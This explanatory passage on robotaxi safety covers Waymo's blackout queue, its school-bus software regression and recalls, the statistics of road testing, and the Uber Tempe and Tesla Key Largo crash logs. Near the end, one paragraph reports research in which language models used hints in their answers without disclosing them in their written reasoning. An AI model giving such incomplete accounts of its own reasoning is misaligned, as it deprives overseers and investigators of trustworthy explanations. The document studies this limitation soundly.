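The same fallback can work well on most days and then fail for a whole fleet. For example, suppose a company has 500 cars on the road and 20 remote agents who each take 30 seconds to answer a question. Together, the agents can answer 40 questions a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car sends the agents one question an hour. That makes about eight questions a minute, so the agents are busy only a fifth of the time and there is no queue.

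In a blackout, each car might have a question after every five minutes of driving. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would ask 100 questions a minute. But a waiting car asks nothing new, so the queue grows only until the cars still driving ask 40 questions a minute:

cars driving = 40 × 5 = 200

cars stopped = 500 − 200 = 300

The agents release 40 cars a minute, so each stop lasts

300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes

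including the 30 seconds for the answer. It takes only about ten minutes from the start of the surge for half the fleet to be standing still.

The delay stays short until questions arrive faster than the agents can answer them. If each car sent a question every 15 minutes, four times as often as usual, the agents would still keep up. A queue begins to build once cars send questions more often than about every 12 minutes. A company that monitors only the delay may therefore get almost no warning before stopped cars fill the streets.

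Doubling the number of agents to 40 would shorten each stop to 1.25 minutes and leave 100 cars stopped at any moment. Eliminating the queue would take about 46 agents, although only about four of them would be busy on an ordinary day. The company could instead reduce the number of questions. If each car sent a question every ten minutes, the original 20 agents could keep stops to 2.5 minutes.

Real fleets may have less spare capacity. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 25 in the example, though not all of Waymo's cars drive at once. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, and all seven companies that Markey's office asked, including Waymo, refused to reveal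 how often their cars need help.

Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem. A single car at a dark signal gets its answer in 30 seconds, so a thousand such tests run one after another would all succeed. The taxiing aircraft's guard avoids this weakness because it does not share its fallback with other aircraft. To test a shared fallback, engineers have to simulate the whole fleet or rehearse an emergency. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

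The blackout also shows a limit to the advice Koopman drew from the Cruise crash, that a car should wait for a person. Waiting after a collision is reasonable because collisions seldom happen to hundreds of cars at once. An earthquake could be an exception, and it might also cut the cars' connection to the agents.

### Rules after the blackout

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions to human agents. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. Losing those checks may matter little, since agents also make mistakes. One agent's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus.

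Regulators had to press Waymo for the number of cars that stalled during the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give the CPUC the number, calling it a trade secret. The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential.

In April 2026 California adopted new rules, some of which take effect in stages. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. The California DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where it operates. Permit applicants must describe when their cars request remote assistance and how quickly agents respond, but the list of required details does not mention a surge in requests from the whole fleet.

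Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", but a stop in a traffic lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout would not qualify because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The new figure would therefore have left out most of the overload, which the CPUC recorded by counting stops of two minutes or more.

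Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed. He asked the state to require proof that robotaxis can handle large-scale incidents. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

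In August, the CPUC nevertheless approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV has since barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes that decision to cars driving through construction zones, not to stalled cars.

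## Waymo and the school buses: a fault that appeared after release

Waymo's cars stood still in the blackout because the company had programmed them to wait for an answer. Earlier that autumn, a software update had caused a regression in how some of them responded to school buses. They stopped or slowed for buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, was still out. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped in that situation.

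### An old courtesy and a new way of predicting

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way if the software classified them as blocking a "priority vehicle", such as a public bus or school bus.

A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car forward, as designed.

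Engineers who tested either part separately might have found nothing wrong. The courtesy feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. The fault came from combining the two, and it mattered when a car had to stay stopped even if it seemed to be in the way.

Waymo's engineers could identify the decision that had gone wrong, unlike the auditor of the imaginary bank. Their update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. According to Waymo's description, the update fixed the rule that used the prediction, but not necessarily the prediction itself.

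### From release to recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 29 October | The Austin school district complains to Waymo |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule |
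| 5 November | Waymo begins to install the fix, car by car |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |
| 20 November | The school district demands a pause during school hours |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

About a week after the broad deployment, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Nobody recognised it as part of a pattern at the time. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. By then the faulty release had been in wide use for several weeks, and it stayed in use for about eight weeks in total.

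NHTSA learned of the problem separately, from the media. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA knew of only this case, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that there had been others.

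Waymo owns all the cars and had finished updating them three weeks before it filed the recall, so the filing did not change how they drove. Its purpose was to put the defect and the remedy on the public record. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault and linked 12 traffic citations to it.

### Cameras on 519 buses

The school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the cameras had caught Waymo cars 12 times by the time the district's lawyer first wrote to the company.

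Three weeks later the count had reached 19. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of these violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

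The cars involved in these five violations may still have been running the old software, so the violations do not show that the fix had failed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until the 17th. The violations still show the risk of keeping every car in service while installing a fix in stages.

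Later violations are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

The district had counted about 1.5 violations a week before the fix was complete. Afterwards it counted five in roughly eight weeks, but because of the holidays, the buses probably ran for only about five of those weeks. At the old rate, five weeks of school would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and there would be a more than 20% chance of five or fewer. The count is therefore consistent with either a partial improvement or none.

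These figures aren't enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. The cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24, in about half a school year, were roughly 0.7% of the total for that period. If Waymo's cars made up 0.7% of the traffic that buses meet, they would be doing as well as everyone else, and if their share was smaller, they would be doing worse. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports a rough calculation that they are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Waymo maintained that they were better. A proper comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked for in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

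Koopman also points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses have cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 21 million of them in Austin. If the cars behaved the same way in other cities, people outside the company probably missed most of the violations.

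### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had gone by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the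 bus, and none hit anyone.

The November update could not have prevented this, even if it had worked perfectly. It addressed cases where a car moves because its software has determined that it is in the way, but this car had stopped correctly and sent the right query. The fallback, which exists to resolve uncertain cases, turned a correct stop into a violation. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote agents around school buses and the criteria they use to let a car proceed.

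Investigators can locate the step that failed because they have the bus's video, the query the car sent and the agent's reply. These records don't show why the agent answered no, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

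The fix may have worked better than this finding suggests, because the faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, while the period since the fix is much longer and Waymo's fleet has grown. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 incidents in the 16 million miles driven during those eight weeks and 30 in the next 150 million miles. Most of the incidents would then have come after the fix, although the rate per mile had fallen by more than 80%. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing.

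Waymo has responded that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. Because Austin's buses have cameras, the absence of citations would be meaningful evidence there. It is weaker evidence in places where a citation depends on a witness, and part of the period fell in the summer holidays.

Waymo has never agreed to stop driving during school hours. NHTSA's director of defect investigations asked about a pause in driving in an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Less than two weeks later, Waymo announced the recall and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

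In its December 2025 request, NHTSA sought explainability as well as operational traceability. It asked for the exact software version involved in each incident and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each possible violation. Where video was not enough to interpret the behaviour fully, Waymo was to add views of what the software had perceived and planned.

### How a release reaches the road

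Waymo tests new software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads before making it standard across the fleet. In simulation, engineers can replay recorded drives with the new version in control, or change details such as a pedestrian's walking speed. Simulation is inexpensive and covers far more driving than any test fleet could. But once the new version behaves differently from the old one, the recording no longer shows how other road users would have responded, so the simulator has to model them. If a fault depends on the car's prediction of what a bus will do next, simulation will reveal it only if the simulated bus gives the same cues as a real one.

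Closed-course tests use real cars and real objects, but they cover only situations that someone chose to stage. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. This structure makes it easier to see what the argument depends on.

The last safeguard is a staged rollout, in which the company installs the release on a few cars, watches them and then extends it to the rest. Waymo's August release reached broad deployment three to four weeks after its official date, and the company later sent out the fix in steps over twelve days.

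Waymo did not explain in the recall report why these stages missed the fault, but its rarity is a plausible reason. Twelve citations in about 16 million miles is one per 1.3 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had run the release for four weeks and driven 400,000 miles, the chance of at least one citation at that rate would have been about 26%. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the cars must have passed buses illegally more often than they were cited, but a single odd event among thousands of trips might not attract attention.

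The timing of the release may also have contributed. Austin's school year began on 19 August, the day before the release, so any road tests during the summer would have involved few school buses.

Engineers who know what to look for can test much more efficiently than this, as Waymo and the district tried to do in the parking lot. But even a targeted test needs many trials. If the two cars had made 100 approaches to a stopped bus in those four hours, and they failed on average once in every 100 encounters, they would still have had a 37% chance of making no mistakes.

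### What miles without a failure prove

The same calculation gives a general limit on testing. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million miles without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that failures happen no more than about three times per million miles.

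Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, a company would need

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

Waymo was driving two million miles a week in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles. The faulty release covered about 16 million miles in its eight weeks of wide use. If nobody had died in that time, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 16 million miles, or about 19 per 100 million, which is 17 times the human rate. So a version of the software can be replaced before anyone could tell from its own record whether it was as safe as a human driver.

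Even Waymo's fleet, which now drives over four million miles a week, would need about 16 months to complete the 275-million-mile test. To finish in eight weeks, it would have to drive about 34 million miles a week.

Butler and Finelli (1993) had described the general problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing can show that software fails less than once in many millions of hours, as aircraft controls require. Backup versions written by separate teams do not solve the problem, because engineers would have to assume that the versions fail independently, and confirming that would also take too much testing to be feasible. A mathematical proof can avoid this limit, but so far only for systems much smaller than a robotaxi's.

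Road safety is easier to demonstrate than aviation safety, because a large fleet can drive 275 million miles. But a company can drive that far only by putting its cars into service, so this evidence cannot be required before deployment.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same for all n miles, but an update can change p. Engineers who count the old version's miles towards the new version's record are assuming that the update made nothing worse, which is what they want to find out.

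Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Koopman argues that if the failures around school buses were new that autumn, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict them. Waymo's statement that the behaviour appeared only with the August release supports this argument.

Discarding the evidence from earlier miles after every update would go too far. An update to the prediction method leaves the brakes, the laser sensors and much of the software unchanged, so the earlier miles remain good evidence about those parts. But it is hard to decide how much to discount those miles. In a conventional program with clear boundaries between its parts, engineers can trace which functions use the changed code and retest them. A change can still affect parts that nobody edited, as in the school-bus fault, where a change to prediction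 altered the behaviour of a courtesy feature.

Companies also cannot avoid updating their software. Waymo fixed this fault with an update, which it released with other changes to how its vehicles behave around school buses. A company that never changed its software would build up a statistical record uninterrupted by updates, but the record would be for a system with known faults.

### Waymo's crash record

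The best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe comes from years of operation across many software versions. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of driving with human benchmarks. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises that paper and notes that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports reductions of 85% for suspected serious injuries, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 96% for crashes at intersections.

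According to Waymo's newer figures, which run through June 2026, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than the human benchmark, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A difference this large is very unlikely to be luck. Even if Waymo had been lucky and the expected number of crashes was 8, the reduction would still be 86%.

Other researchers have found smaller but still large differences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in a study of roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash-rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and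 only 35% in San Francisco. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of new cars with modern safety features.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts note the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so these comparisons may not hold on other roads. The comparisons also average over many software versions and situations. The 271 million miles behind the latest figures are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but each version of the software drove only a fraction of them.

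The school-bus fault did not appear in this record because no car hit anyone. A crash rate cannot reveal a dangerous behaviour until it causes a crash. If a child is in the way only once in several thousand times that a car passes a stopped bus, the statistics will look excellent until the first injury.

Waymo can use the record to argue against the pause that the district demanded. If its cars crash much less often than human drivers, taking them off the road for eight hours a day might lead to more injuries overall, as passengers switch to other cars. The argument is weaker because Waymo had alternatives to a full pause. Koopman mentions that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking software to keep away from the buses. Either would have kept most of the safety benefit while engineers checked whether the fix worked.

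### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo recalled its cars several more times in 2026 over other problems found in use. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

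The recalled software goes back to March 2022, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles before the event that prompted the recall, so the fault was not a regression. On the same day as that event, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Engineers can apply such a restriction before they repair the software or fully understand the fault. But it depends on predicting where the danger will occur, which is easier for floods than for school buses.

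In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in Arizona and California (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. After California's freeway ban, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country.

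On 19 November Waymo recalled its fleet again, by now 4,488 vehicles, over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy. On the same day it filed a separate recall over how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished installing the update for that fault on 6 November, the day NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus fix.

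## Crash records from Uber and Tesla: what an audit trail shows

NHTSA had to ask Waymo why its cars had passed school buses, because the company held the records. After a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, Uber gave investigators a detailed log, which they used to find several design faults. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the victims' lawyers spent almost a year and a half asking Tesla for comparable records before recovering them from the car's computer.

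### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed her at about 39 mph. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label in the timeline came from radar and the rest from lidar, a laser sensor.

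| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path and the car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
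| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; too late to steer around her, and the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | bicycle | an alert sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | the safety driver turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Most labels came with a goal. For example, the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

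Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It then had no way to work out how fast the object was moving or in which direction, because that takes two positions:

velocity = (new position − old position) / time between them

The software therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for a second position, the software could calculate a path again, but the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" was to travel along the road, not across it. The correct label would not have been enough by itself, because Uber had given pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure her movement.

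### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in any emergency that called for hard braking or a very sudden change in braking. The delay gave the software time to check whether the danger was real and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms, which also limit the safeguards on aircraft.

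After that second, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently.

Another setting limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² for each second. The strongest braking allowed was 7 m/s², so reaching it took

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

which was longer than the time left, even without the delay. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which shortens the build-up to 0.35 seconds. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that a car braking this way from 1.2 seconds onwards would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39.

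The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could have served as an independent safeguard. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

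The last safeguard was the safety driver. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. People who oversee a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had not done enough to counter this.

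### From the log to the repairs

Engineers could trace each fault in the log to a rule they could change. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

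The log does not show why the lidar software classified the woman as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something unknown. Uber could make the car safer without knowing this, by changing how the next part of the software handled an unstable label. It could also have made this change before the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers had reported people crossing between junctions.

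Uber then replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started to brake more than four seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, and the new version contained other changes, so the replay cannot be used to work out how much each repair contributed. Uber also reported that removing the delay had caused no additional false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, while the Tempe car had been going 44 mph.

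Investigators could check parts of Uber's log against other records. Volvo's control units had stored the car's movements around the impact, and their data matched Uber's log. The safety driver said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. However, to learn what the software had detected and predicted, investigators relied on a data summary and a playback that Uber prepared.

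### The missing snapshot in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

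Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes of the crash the car had packed its sensor video, crash-recorder data and other records into one file and sent it to Tesla. The car then deleted its own copy. Tesla calls such a file a snapshot and can turn it into an annotated video of what the software detected and planned to do.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla handed over video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation. Tesla files snapshots under one identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. It searched for both identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent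 the file.

The police had also missed the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, an investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. A technician copied data from one and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

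In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but this could have started a software update and overwritten the deleted file. The plaintiffs instead gave an exact copy of the computer's storage to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had taken such computers apart for years. He found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

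What happened to Tesla's copy is still unclear. The judge, Beth Bloom, wrote that Tesla had possessed the data all along. At the trial, the manager of Tesla's Autopilot software said that somebody had probably deleted or moved it by accident, but could not explain how or why, according to Law360. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe that Tesla hid the data. Bloom found Tesla negligent, but did not find enough evidence of intent, and ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and analysing the file.

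### What the snapshot settled

The recovered data showed that the software had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, but had planned a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet per second, so it would have reached the vehicle roughly 1.9 seconds after detecting it and the pedestrian roughly 1.3 seconds after detecting them.

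Both sides used the same video. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. That is true only if he could have seen the end of the road well before the software detected the vehicle, because the 1.9 seconds after detection was not plenty of time. The plaintiffs' lawyer emphasised that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. The log showed what the software had detected and planned, but not what Tesla should have designed it to do.

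The plaintiffs told the jury that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's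 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that evidence about the dispute over the log data had unfairly prejudiced the jury. If the snapshot helps Tesla's case, as its lawyer says, the company harmed itself by failing to find it.

The snapshot became public only because the case went to trial. Tesla has since settled other lawsuits over fatal crashes, including one in California in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access so much that he could no longer extract the data from a similar crash.

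An independent reading of the records can also help a manufacturer, because the same finding would be easier to dismiss if it came only from the company. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### When one network does everything

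Uber's log was informative because separate modules handled detection, labelling, prediction and braking, and passed each other results that people can read. An investigator could follow "bicycle", "stationary" and "braking suppressed" without understanding the calculations behind them.

An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. Researchers at Nvidia demonstrated this in 2016 with a network of about 250,000 parameters that steered a car using a single front camera. Tesla and the British company Wayve now use much larger networks of this general kind.

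If such a network had been driving in Tempe, a complete log would have contained the images, the commands and a huge number of intermediate values. It would have shown that the car did not brake, but investigators could not have told from it whether the network had failed to detect the woman, had expected her to stand still, or had learned to delay braking. Each of these faults would need a different fix, and retraining the network to correct one could cause regressions elsewhere.

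Modules also have a drawback. Uber's software lost track of the woman's movement because it forced her into one of a few categories and tied all its other data about her to that label. An end-to-end network doesn't depend on such labels, so it might have avoided this fault. Such a network may well drive better on average but still be harder to repair after a crash.

Developers can partly make up for the missing labels by training the network to produce other outputs alongside its driving commands, such as boxes around pedestrians or a map of the lanes. These outputs show that the network has information about a pedestrian, but not that it uses that information when driving. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues illustrated the problem with a network that learns from recordings of human drivers. If the camera can see the brake light on the dashboard, the network may learn to brake when the light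 is on, because the two always occur together in the recordings. Such a network could fail to brake for pedestrians even if it drew perfect boxes around them.

Replaying a crash in simulation gives better evidence of a cause, because engineers can change one detail of the scene at a time, as the auditor did with the bank's refused applicant. If the network brakes only when engineers remove the bicycle, the bicycle contributed to the failure, at least in this case. But usually only the manufacturer has a working copy of the exact software version.

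Some systems explain driving in words. Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving it did not control, so its comments were an interpretation of another driver's behaviour. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes down its reasoning before it plans a path. Its developers rewarded it in training when the reasoning matched the path, but a match does not prove that the reasoning produced the path.

An AI model's explanation of its answer can sound complete and still leave out the real cause. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions for language models. When the models used a hint to choose their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Those models are now old and were not driving cars, but investigators should still treat a car's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by replay.

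### What an audit trail needs

An audit trail has to be complete enough to distinguish between possible causes. Speed and braking data alone would have shown that Uber's car barely slowed before hitting the woman, but would have revealed none of the design faults. In Key Largo, the front-camera video that Tesla first handed over showed the road but not what the software had detected.

The records also need a common clock. At 43 mph a car travels almost two metres in a tenth of a second, so a small difference between two clocks can lead a reconstruction to place a pedestrian in the wrong lane or reverse the order of events. Even in Tempe, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the safety driver took the wheel.

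Every record needs to include the software version, since an update can change the behaviour under investigation. The NTSB could identify the version in the Tempe car and establish that Uber's other Volvos were running it too, so the fault was present in the whole fleet.

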